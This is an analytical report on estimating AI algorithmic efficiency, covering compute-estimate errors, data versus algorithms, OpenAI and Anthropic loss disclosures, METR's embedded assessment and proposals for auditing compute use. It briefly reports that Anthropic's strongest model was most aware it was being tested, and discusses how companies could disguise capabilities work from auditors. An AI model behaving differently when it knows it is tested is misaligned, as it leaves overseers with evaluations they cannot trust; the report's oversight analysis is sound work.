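Parker Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) raised a more serious problem with the 3x estimate. The model behind the estimate assumes that all laboratories have equally good algorithms and data at any one time, and that these improve steadily. But some laboratories have better algorithms and data than others, and this affects how much compute they choose to use.

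The bias can go in either direction. Suppose frontier capability rises 0.55 units in a year while training compute grows 5x, and the true k is 0.168. Compute then accounts for 0.27 units and better methods for 0.28, which is an efficiency gain of 5.3x. The analyst doesn't know k and estimates it by comparing two laboratories in the same year, one of which used ten times as much compute as the other.

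| The laboratory with more compute has | Estimated k | Estimated gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good methods | 0.168 | 5.3x |
| Better methods, worth 0.1 units | 0.211 | 2.7x |
| Worse methods, worth 0.1 units | 0.125 | 17x |

If better laboratories also spend more, the analyst attributes some of the gains from their skill to compute and underestimates algorithmic progress. The analyst overestimates it if weaker laboratories spend more to make up for poor methods. In Whitfill's simulations, the error reached 4x in both directions. Speculatively applying some experimental results, Whitfill suggested that the published exponential growth rate could be nine times too high, which would reduce the estimated progress from 3x a year to about 1.1x.

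Ho called the objection potentially devastating. Estimating k within families of models partly answers it, because a single developer's skill cancels out of the comparison. But the sample is only twelve models, all from Meta, and the estimate assumes that other laboratories gain as much from extra compute as Meta did.

Ho still defends a rate of several-fold a year because different methods and individual cases support it. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scored far higher on a broad exam-style test, which implies 2x to 5x a year. Dario Amodei of Anthropic guessed in 2025 that the rate was about 4x a year.

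Steven Byrnes, a researcher who says he has no experience of training language models, disputes that this agreement means much. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues that the 3x for pretraining, the 3x for prices and Amodei's 4x measure different things and are similar only by coincidence. Amodei's figure may also count some gains twice. When a developer buys more chips, the extra communication can lower utilisation from, say, 60% to 40%. Engineers who bring it back to 60% may regard their work as a 1.5x improvement in algorithms, but an outsider who calculates training compute at 60% utilisation has already counted that improvement as compute.

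The evidence supports the rough claim that efficiency improves severalfold each year better than any specific number. The estimates closest to what an overseer wants to know have the least reliable inputs. The price-based estimate has the most reliable inputs, but it measures the cost of using models.

### If a compute figure is five times too high

Estimating training efficiency requires knowing how much compute each model used. This is easy to work out for some open-weight models. Pretraining takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per weight for each token, or word fragment, that the model reads. A simple network with 30 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers of closed models usually publish neither number, so analysts guess from chip counts, prices and the performance of similar models.

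Suppose efficiency actually improves 6x a year, and an analyst comparing two equally capable models overstates the compute of one of them fivefold. The error's effect on the estimated rate depends on which model's compute is overstated and how far apart the two models were released.

| Time between the two models | Older model overstated | Newer model overstated |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 150x | 0.24x |
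| 1 year | 30x | 1.2x |
| 2 years | 13x | 2.7x |
| 3 years | 10x | 3.5x |

Overstating a model's compute can bias estimates of efficiency progress in either direction. Catch-up comparisons often set an older closed model from a leading company against a newer open-weight model, so overstating the closed model's compute makes catch-up look too fast. In comparisons among leading models, compute estimates are usually worst for the newest ones, and overstating those makes progress look too slow. Comparing models at least two or three years apart reduces the error in the estimated rate, but the rate then describes past progress. If the analyst overstates every model's compute by the same factor, the error cancels out.

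The fitted line has the same problem. Overstating a model's compute fivefold lowers its b by 0.168 × ln(5), or 0.27 units, which is nearly a year of algorithmic progress. In the earlier example, capability rose by 0.55 units and the analyst believed that compute had grown 5x. If the newest model in fact used no more compute than the one before it, the whole rise came from algorithms, and algorithmic efficiency grew 26x instead of 5.3x. Effective compute grew 26x either way. The error changes how much growth is attributed to each driver but not the total, so it matters to a regulator who relies on compute limits but not to a forecaster who only wants to know how fast capability is growing.

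Errors of this size do occur. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said in December 2026 that people often overestimate the compute behind the company's models, as 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports. MIRI's early calculations gave a rate of about 200x, but correcting a few wrong entries in the compute database lowered it.

Random errors do not cancel out in MIRI's method either, because the method selects the models with the lowest compute figures. Any model whose compute is badly underestimated is likely to end up on the line. Missing models also distort the slopes. OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level earlier and perhaps with less compute, but no good estimate of its compute exists, so Grok 3 set the starting point.

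An analyst can find such errors by removing one model at a time and recalculating the rate. If the rate changes severalfold, it depends on a figure that one company has not disclosed. The analyst can also check whether the rate holds over longer intervals, where a single wrong figure matters less.

### Better data under the name of algorithms

A rate of 10x a year seems hard to believe when compounded. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, came almost six years after GPT-2, so at that rate it would be nearly a million times as efficient. Yet the two models have broadly similar designs.

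Beren Millidge proposed in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of the gain in algorithmic efficiency comes from changes in training data. Developers have moved from barely selected web text to filtered and synthetic data, along with examples they pay experts to write. Millidge thinks most recent changes to the networks themselves have had a tiny effect by comparison.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's site, tested the idea by training small models with different combinations of publicly known model recipes and public text collections, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. It then measured how much compute each combination needed to reach the same score on a set of ten fairly easy tests. Replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text cut the compute 12-fold, and changing the recipe cut it 3.7-fold. On a logarithmic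 scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the two gains.

Per year, that is 1.51x for data and 1.24x for recipes. Multiplying the two gives 1.87x, but making both changes at once yielded only 1.57x. Over six years, that is a 15-fold saving instead of a 44-fold one. Some of the gains evidently overlap, although the experimenters found that the two kinds of improvement contributed mostly independently to test scores.

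The experiment probably understates the progress of leading laboratories. Its largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, ten million times fewer than a run of 10²⁶, and it did not include synthetic data, text from paid experts or RL. It may also exaggerate the importance of data relative to recipes because its runs were small. Small models have less capacity to spare for poor text than large ones, which can absorb nearly everything, and many recipe changes are meant to keep very large runs stable. Larger controlled experiments are needed to measure how far efficiency gains depend on scale.

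Byrnes reached a similar division from a single case. In early 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's nanochat matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for about $73 of training, compared with roughly $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes guesses that this 600-fold saving is the product of 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from learning algorithms, 2.5x from engineering and 8x from data. Without the hardware, the saving is 100-fold in seven years, or 1.9x a year, and data accounts for about 45% of it on a logarithmic scale.

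Better training data explains only part of the gap between the estimates. The 3x estimate for 2012 to 2023 is based on how well models predict two fixed collections of text, and carefully chosen training data helps much less with that than with exam questions. The benchmark-based estimates include the full benefit of better data, which is another reason they are higher. Ho thinks data quality matters a great deal but is not convinced that it explains the whole gap, since some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and artificial data still found very fast progress.

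The boundary between data and algorithms also depends partly on definitions. Several readers pointed out in reply to Byrnes that developers use algorithms to filter text and generate artificial examples, and that the tasks used in RL would be useless to a developer who had not first invented the training method.

The distinction matters to an overseer mainly because some data costs money. Surge AI, which supplies training data to AI companies, had revenue of over $1 billion by August 2025, and Ho reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including the environments in which models practise tasks during RL. An auditor could find this spending in contracts and accounts, but could not find a new training recipe there. Artificial data falls in between, because the developer needs chips to generate it but outsiders would see only ordinary inference.

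Progress from better data may also run out. Most of the collections in the Patel experiment are selections from the same web crawl, and choosing more carefully from a fixed stock can only help so much. The experiment did not test whether artificial text can extend that stock without harming the models.

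## Checking efficiency against developers' internal data

Outsiders disagree about algorithmic efficiency largely because they have to guess how much compute each model used and how good it was before reinforcement learning. Developers know both. In the last four months of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published some of these figures, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined more of them inside Anthropic. Analysts can use the disclosures to test estimates made from published models, and sometimes to tell whether those estimates are too high or too low.

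### The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), released the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed that developers use loss as a common yardstick. He acknowledged that the figures help competitors but thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

The loss is the average of −ln(p) over the test text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the correct token a 40% chance would have a loss of 0.92, and one that always gave it a 47% chance would have a loss of 0.76. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so their perplexities would be 2.5 and 2.1.

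overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and that OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76. 机器之心 gives 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, the strongest model OpenAI had released by November, and 0.732 for an unreleased OpenAI model.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) plots the 13 models by release date and fits two straight lines that meet at a break. Loss fell 0.022 a year until February 2026 and 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes OpenAI's unreleased model. The ratio is uncertain, and 机器之心 reports METR's range as roughly four to ten.

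### What a fall in loss implies for efficiency

Loss falls when a developer spends more compute on pretraining and when it uses that compute better. Over a limited range, the relationship is close to

loss = constant − s × log₁₀(effective compute)

where s is the amount by which loss falls when effective compute rises tenfold. A developer can measure s by training several sizes of model with one recipe. Outsiders have to assume a value, and the answer depends heavily on it.

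| Assumed s | Growth in effective compute before February 2026 | Growth afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.8x a year | 1,300x a year |
| 0.10 | 1.7x a year | 36x a year |
| 0.15 | 1.4x a year | 11x a year |

"Seven times faster" therefore applies to the logarithm. With s at 0.10, effective compute went from 0.7 doublings a year to 5.2.

An analyst can't tell from the loss figures how much of those doublings came from compute and how much from algorithms. Growth of 36x could come from 5x more compute and 7.3x better algorithms, from 12x more compute and 3x better algorithms, or from compute alone. To calculate the efficiency rate, the analyst has to divide by the growth in training compute, which requires knowing how many FLOP were used to train each model.

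Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o gives a rough estimate of s. GPT-4.5 was larger, and its loss was 0.028 lower. If it took three times the compute with similar methods, s was about 0.06, and if it took ten times the compute, s was about 0.03. If s is 0.06, the fall since February (about 0.12 along METR's fitted line) corresponds to a 100-fold rise in effective compute in nine months. No developer increases its training compute that quickly, so either better methods produced much of the gain or the test exaggerates it.

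Better methods don't necessarily mean that methods improved faster in 2026, though. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a set of LessWrong posts, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model from around the time of the break as two years of research arriving at once. gw presents this as the default explanation, not as established fact, and criticizes METR's analysis for leaving it out. The numbers fit it fairly well. Two years of unused progress at 6x a year would come to 36x, and tripling the compute would bring the total to 108x.

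An analyst who accepts gw's account should average over both the stall and the catch-up. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, loss fell by about 0.15, or 0.04 a year. With s at 0.06, that means effective compute grew 4.7x a year, far below the 15x to 50x that the three-driver formula gave for the industry. Part of the difference is probably due to compute and research effort that went into RL, which is not reflected in pretraining loss.

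### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic responded on 4 December, when Kaplan published loss values for its models since Claude 1. The table gives the main values as 机器之心 reports them. The scores are from AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of Epoch AI's capability index.

| Model | Date | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | |
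| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, notes from Kaplan's post that each company measures loss on its own data in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Claude's loss values are about a third of OpenAI's, but this does not make Claude three times better at prediction.

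Comparing percentage declines removes the difference in units, but not the difference in text. Anthropic's loss fell about 6% a year between Claude 1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while OpenAI's fell about 2.4% a year before its break. This gap gives some support to gw's view that OpenAI had stalled. Since the break, OpenAI's loss has fallen about 19% a year.

Whether Anthropic sped up as much depends on which models the analyst counts. Among released models, loss fell by roughly 10% a year between April and the autumn of 2026. Among the three unreleased models, it fell by about 22% a year, but over only three months. Mixing the two groups is risky because a developer may finish a model months before releasing it, so a curve that ends with unreleased models will look steeper than one with only released models, even if the pace is constant. For example, Anthropic already had a model with a loss of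 0.238 in August, before it released Fable 5.2 at 0.237.

### Most Claude models used less than 10²⁶ operations

Anthropic revealed on the same day that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Its chief architect, Sam McCandlish, added that some of these models advanced the frontier and that some took far less compute. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he acknowledged that releasing this information would put Anthropic at some competitive disadvantage. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute were usually too high.

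Overstating the compute of the newer model in a pair makes progress look too slow, so efficiency estimates are probably too low when the newer model is a 2026 Claude model.

The correction shouldn't be applied to other developers without evidence. McCandlish said Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals but cannot see their figures. The correction also rests on a ceiling, which is weaker evidence than a measurement. Models at 10²⁵ and 9 × 10²⁵ would both fall under it, and the difference between them equals more than a year of progress at 6x per year.

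Efficiency estimates also depend on what counts as training compute. Kaplan attributes the low figures to algorithmic progress, which he thinks has dominated recent gains in capability. He expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in one run. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments and synthetic data use so much of it. If a developer uses 10²⁶ FLOP to generate training examples and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model on them, but reports only the training run, the improvement from the examples looks like a gain in efficiency.

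### Equal loss, unequal capability

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool and uses it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The most important one for measuring efficiency is that loss does not measure anything a model learns through RL.

OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same loss but different scores. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of that difference to RL.

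| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, which is well over a year of progress at the pace Epoch AI has measured for frontier models. An analyst working from loss alone would see almost no progress between them, and would also rank GPT-4.5 above o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Claude scores also rose without a change in loss. Three successive Sonnet models had a loss of 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5 in eight months.

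Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, measured how common this is, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He calculated their loss directly, on text written after all of them had finished training. He then fitted

capability = a + β₁ × loss + β₂ × release date

so that β₂ is the yearly gain among models with equal loss. It came to 6.9 points a year on Epoch AI's index, against 13.3 points for the best open-weight models overall. The ratio is 52%, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. About half the progress of these models therefore happened without any improvement in loss. Ivanov doubts that the figure carries over to the leading closed models, but it is the only measurement of its kind that outsiders can repeat.

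Kaplan also objects that a developer can easily make loss look worse. It can change how training winds down at the end, add a second training objective, or use test text whose format differs slightly from the training data. None of these has to weaken the finished product, and customers don't pay for low loss. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could still be arbitrarily capable. A company that only publishes its loss as a statistic has little reason to make it look worse, but a rule that depends on loss would give it much more reason.

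The remaining drawback is that a cap on loss would push developers to apply heavier RL to smaller pretrained models, which Kaplan considers riskier. In Anthropic's automated tests, its larger models misbehaved less, with misbehavior scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. He calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was the most aware that it was being tested.

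### Doubts about the loss figures

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives several reasons to distrust the shape of OpenAI's curve. One is that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The new one has about twice the vocabulary, so it tends to cut the same text into fewer tokens. Suppose a passage is 300 tokens under the old tokenizer and 270 under the new one, and two models predict it equally well, each with a total loss of 273. The loss per token is then 0.91 for the model using the old tokenizer and 1.01 for the model using the new one.

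An uncorrected difference of that size is 0.10, more than METR's line fell in the three years before the break. If OpenAI did not adjust for it, the flat stretch after GPT-4 hides real progress and the break looks sharper than it was. The difference could not have produced the steep fall from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 Astra unless the tokenizer changed again. Ivanov avoided the problem by calculating loss in a way that doesn't depend on the tokenizer.

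The choice of test text may also have distorted the result. OpenAI used code from its own codebase, and it concedes that the sample is small. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact, because recent models train on much more code than older ones did and so would improve faster on this test than on text in general. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but unlikely. Ivanov's results also count against it. He measured loss on code, web pages and a mixture of other text, and the choice made little difference to his main finding. But he tested open-weight models, and OpenAI may have changed its training mix more abruptly than their developers did. Publishing the loss of the same 13 models on several kinds of text would settle the matter.

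Capability indexes don't show a break of the same size. METR's hypothesis, summarised in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how well they turn extra output tokens into better answers, so a gain in pretraining may not appear in scores straight away. METR proposed this in a note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports. Until someone tests the hypothesis, the sevenfold figure describes OpenAI's pretraining and is a poor guide to how much faster its products improved.

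### What METR could see inside Anthropic

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October 2026, announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The assessors publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

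The first large result of this access was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff inside the company between 12 August and 29 October, who interviewed about fifteen employees. METR accepted free use of Claude but no payment. It reviewed the performance of released and unreleased models, along with data on training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

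METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On AECI, the growth rate since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Outsiders could not have established that, because they don't have the compute figures.

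That finding makes it possible to calculate how fast algorithms are improving, which loss alone does not. In the earlier example, training compute grows 5x a year and algorithmic efficiency 3x, so effective compute grows 15x. If capability starts to rise r times as fast, and each doubling of effective compute still adds the same amount of capability, effective compute now grows 15ʳ-fold a year. Dividing by the 5x growth in training compute gives the new rate for algorithms.

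| Speed-up in capability (r) | Growth in effective compute, per year | Algorithms, if compute still grows 5x |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 20x | 3.9x |
| 1.4 | 44x | 8.9x |
| 1.9 | 172x | 34x |
| 2.9 | 2,570x | 515x |

A range of 1.1 to 2.9 thus becomes 4x to 500x. The bottom row is hardly believable as a yearly gain in training efficiency, which suggests that the assumption behind the table fails at high speed-ups, probably because RL adds more capability per operation than further pretraining does. Even the cautious 1.4 puts the rate of algorithmic progress near or above the top of the range that Bengio and colleagues give for the industry.

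The speed-up also depends on a few models. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's AECI chart with different selections and finds that a one-time jump with the first Mythos model, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old slope, fits quite well. With that multiplier, the calculation above gives 17x a year for algorithms. A jump also affects forecasts differently from a steeper slope, because it doesn't repeat every year.

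Readers cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the information could speed up other developers. Their agreement let Anthropic redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have ended the argument. Lorica notes that METR also could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

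An outsider can treat the result much like an auditor's opinion, which is published without the working papers. It is most valuable where it corrects what the company has published. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes such a case. In its public August risk report, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put the central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one indicator implied 1.97. The public sentence was accurate, but it left readers with a lower figure than the evidence supported.

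The risk report also had practical consequences, because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI about doubles the pace of progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) points out that Anthropic's share-listing document said the company "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Even with most of the data missing, an analyst can see where the wording differs between the company's public report, its share-listing document and METR's review.

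### Logging compute by purpose

Anthropic's September proposal included regular measurements that would not depend on a special investigation. Laboratories would report how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how they divide their compute. By Anthropic's count, which relies on ratings by its own models, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August. PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026) reports the same figure. Anthropic expects the numbers to shift if developers agree to slow down together.

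The research share and the oversight figures describe how a laboratory works, and neither can be converted into a rate of efficiency. Data on compute allocation is closer to what an outsider needs. The largest error in estimating training costs from company accounts came from not knowing what share of R&D compute goes to final runs.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a way to produce and check allocation figures. Each company would keep a database of every job run on its chips, recording the chip-hours used, the type of chip, the time, and the person or account responsible. Entries for R&D jobs would also include the code and datasets. Those for inference jobs would include the model, the number of tokens, and the text, unless the customer's contract forbids keeping the text. If an AI agent started the job, the entry would link to that agent, so an auditor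 could trace a chain of work back to its origin.

The company then converts all chips to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and estimates how many were idle. It sorts the rest into work that improves capabilities and work that doesn't, using AI classifiers and human reviewers. Anything with a positive effect on capabilities counts as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with an invented company:

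| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the output later used in training | 2% |
| Idle | 7% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| Other R&D | 4% |

The company would publish such a table perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, its chip-conversion ratios and an estimate of its error. An outside auditor would verify it. Dean and Larsen want the figures to appear where false statements carry penalties, ideally in financial filings, so that executives have a reason to check their own staff.

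The report would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects from the non-capabilities categories, with larger projects more likely to appear. If disguised capabilities work made up 10% of the compute in those categories, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one disguised project. At 2%, the chance would be 45%. An auditor would still have to recognise the project from the description its owner wrote.

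The proposal has known loopholes. A company can avoid logging capabilities work by running it on someone else's chips. It can also describe capabilities research as safety work or product maintenance, since many projects fit both descriptions and Dean and Larsen concede that they have no crisp definition. A company could do either without an outright lie, so they recommend that it explicitly state that it has done neither. Executives could still deceive the auditor, or a group of employees could hide work from the executives. Dean and Larsen consider the basic scheme too weak to verify a slowdown, when companies would have strong reasons to cheat, but they argue that additional measures could keep the error at about 6% even then.

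If the 6% error is a share of all the company's compute, it is large in absolute terms. OpenAI had roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and 6% of that is about 100,000 chips. A 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 52,000, so the error is large enough to cover one such run and almost a second. If the invented company cut capabilities R&D to 20% of its compute under a slowdown, it could report 20% when the true share was 26%, nearly a third more.

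The categories wouldn't reveal the size of a single training run either, because capabilities R&D combines final training with experiments and data generation. An auditor with access to the database could add up the chip-hours used for one model and convert them to FLOP, a figure that every outside estimate of efficiency lacks. The public table would not include that figure unless the rules required a separate line for it.

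Company accounts offer a partial check on hidden chips. If the average price is $2 per H100-equivalent hour, a company that pays $8 billion for computing in a quarter should have about 4 billion of these hours in its database. If it logged only 3 billion, the auditor should ask whether it paid more than the average price or left out a supplier. The accounts would not reveal unlogged compute that a partner provided for free.

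## Testing how far efficiency gains depend on spending

A log of research compute is most useful to an overseer if better algorithms depend on that compute. If a laboratory could keep improving its methods on a fixed stock of chips, limits on compute would restrain spending and hardware but not algorithmic progress. But if efficiency gains need ever larger training runs or ever more experiments, limiting compute also slows those gains, including the ones outsiders can't see.

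Researchers have directly tested how run size affects efficiency gains by training small models. For the effect of experiments, they rely on economic models and the record of one company. Efficiency gains may also increase spending, because cheaper training can lead developers to spend more.

### Methods that pay off in larger runs

A scale-dependent improvement saves proportionally more compute as the training run gets larger. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* is the most direct test for this kind of improvement. Researchers at MIT trained small language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade and compared how much compute each design needed to reach the same pretraining loss.

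The most important innovation was the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. The older LSTM (long short-term memory) design reads text one token at a time, while a Transformer can process a whole passage at once. Epoch AI reports that in the first version of the study, from November 2025, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Its advantage roughly quadrupled when compute increased 30-fold. A later version compares the designs at two levels of loss and finds gaps of 7.9x and 29x.

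By contrast, when the researchers removed several later refinements from a modern Transformer, such as newer ways of encoding word positions and stabilising the network, the gap between the two versions hardly changed with size. Most refinements saved less than a factor of two individually, and their savings overlapped. Multiplying the separate savings, including the one from replacing the LSTM, would give a 21.7x gain, but all the changes together gave 7.9x.

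Even after the researchers added published estimates for better data, tokenizers and mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the network for each token), the total gain at small scale stayed below 100x, while the best-known estimate of algorithmic progress, about 3x a year, implies 22,000x between 2012 and 2023. Scale could explain most of the difference. When the researchers extended their trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the size of a typical notable run in 2023, the total gain came to about 3,360x. The Transformer contributed 352x of that, and dividing compute better between network size and data, which also helps more at large scale, contributed another 3.7x. Changes that work equally well at any scale contributed 2.6x. The 88% share for scale-dependent changes comes from this breakdown.

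The extrapolation is the weak point. The experiments ran between 10¹³ and 10¹⁸ FLOP, and those with LSTMs stopped below 10¹⁷. The first version extended the results to 10²³, five orders of magnitude past the largest run, and estimated a gain of over 20,000x. Such an estimate is very sensitive to the assumed exponent. A straight line through the two measured points on logarithmic scales makes the Transformer's advantage grow as compute to the power 0.42, which gives about 14,000x at 10²³ FLOP. An exponent a quarter smaller gives about 2,800x, and one a quarter larger gives about 65,000x.

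When the researchers tested errors of that size, the scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain, measured in logarithms. "Most" is therefore a safer claim than 88%. But they found very little published work on training LSTMs at scale, so better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. A frontier run of 10²⁶ FLOP is also a hundred million times larger than the largest run in the experiments.

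Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) tested the same distinction on a smaller scale in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. They trained a simple language model at two sizes, adding methods they had classified in advance as compute-independent or compute-dependent. The compute-independent methods together gave gains of up to 3.5x. The compute-dependent methods made the smaller model worse and left the larger one roughly at the baseline. This fits the theory, but the experiment did not reach the scale at which those methods should beat the baseline, so the evidence for their large gains comes from other researchers' results.

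Sanderson and colleagues conclude that restricting hardware would slow progress without stopping it. Judging by their numbers, it could slow progress considerably, because the 3.5x gain came from changes that took the field several years to find, yet it is little more than one year's gain at 3x a year.

### What a freeze on run size would leave

*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, uses the first version's figures to estimate how much efficiency would have improved without bigger training runs. Between 2017 and 2025, algorithmic efficiency rose 21,400-fold, or 3.5x a year, at the compute that developers actually used. With compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have risen 155-fold, or 1.9x a year.

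In the running example, training compute grows 5x a year and algorithmic efficiency 3x, so algorithms supply 41% of the growth in effective compute on a log scale. How much of that growth lies beyond an overseer's reach depends on how much a freeze on run size slows algorithmic progress. If the freeze halves that progress on a log scale, algorithms still deliver 1.7x a year, about 20% of the original growth. If it removes 88%, they deliver 1.14x a year, about 5%.

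Forethought thinks even the 13-month figure may overstate how fast progress would be under a freeze, because almost all of the 155-fold gain comes from the one-time switch to the Transformer. The gain from mixture-of-experts designs may also depend on scale more than the MIT study assumed when it used a constant 2x. One other paper estimates a gain of 7x at 10²² FLOP and another estimates 20x at 10²⁰ FLOP, and in both the gain keeps growing with compute.

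All of this concerns pretraining loss. For RL, nobody has published a curve relating compute to efficiency gains. Forethought suspects that RL depends on scale, because a model has to succeed at a task some of the time before there is anything to reward, and small models level off at much lower performance than larger, longer-trained ones. It is even less clear how much gains from better data depend on scale. In one paper that Forethought cites, filtering out poor text helps small training runs but hurts sufficiently large ones.

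Recent events count against run size as the main explanation. Anson Ho points out in Epoch AI's newsletter that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, and that better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do. Since then, Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models used fewer than 10²⁶ FLOP, and METR has ruled out faster growth in training compute as the reason Anthropic's progress sped up. A cap on the size of a single run would have done little to slow that progress unless it had been well below 10²⁶ FLOP.

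### Measuring against last year's methods

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that scale inflates measured efficiency but thinks the effect is small in the figures AI companies use. This matters as much for an overseer who wants to know what a freeze would achieve as it does for the debate about a software intelligence explosion.

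The bias arises when compute grows after a discovery. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a method cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵. Measuring it at the larger size credits the inventors with savings that came from the larger run. But a company probably compares this year's methods with last year's, and its runs have not grown a thousandfold in between. The table follows another of his hypothetical examples, in which a company trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026.

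| | New methods at 2026 compute | New methods at 2025 compute |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used by the 2026 methods | 3 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| Compute the 2025 methods would need to match them | 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Efficiency gain | 3.3x | 2.5x |

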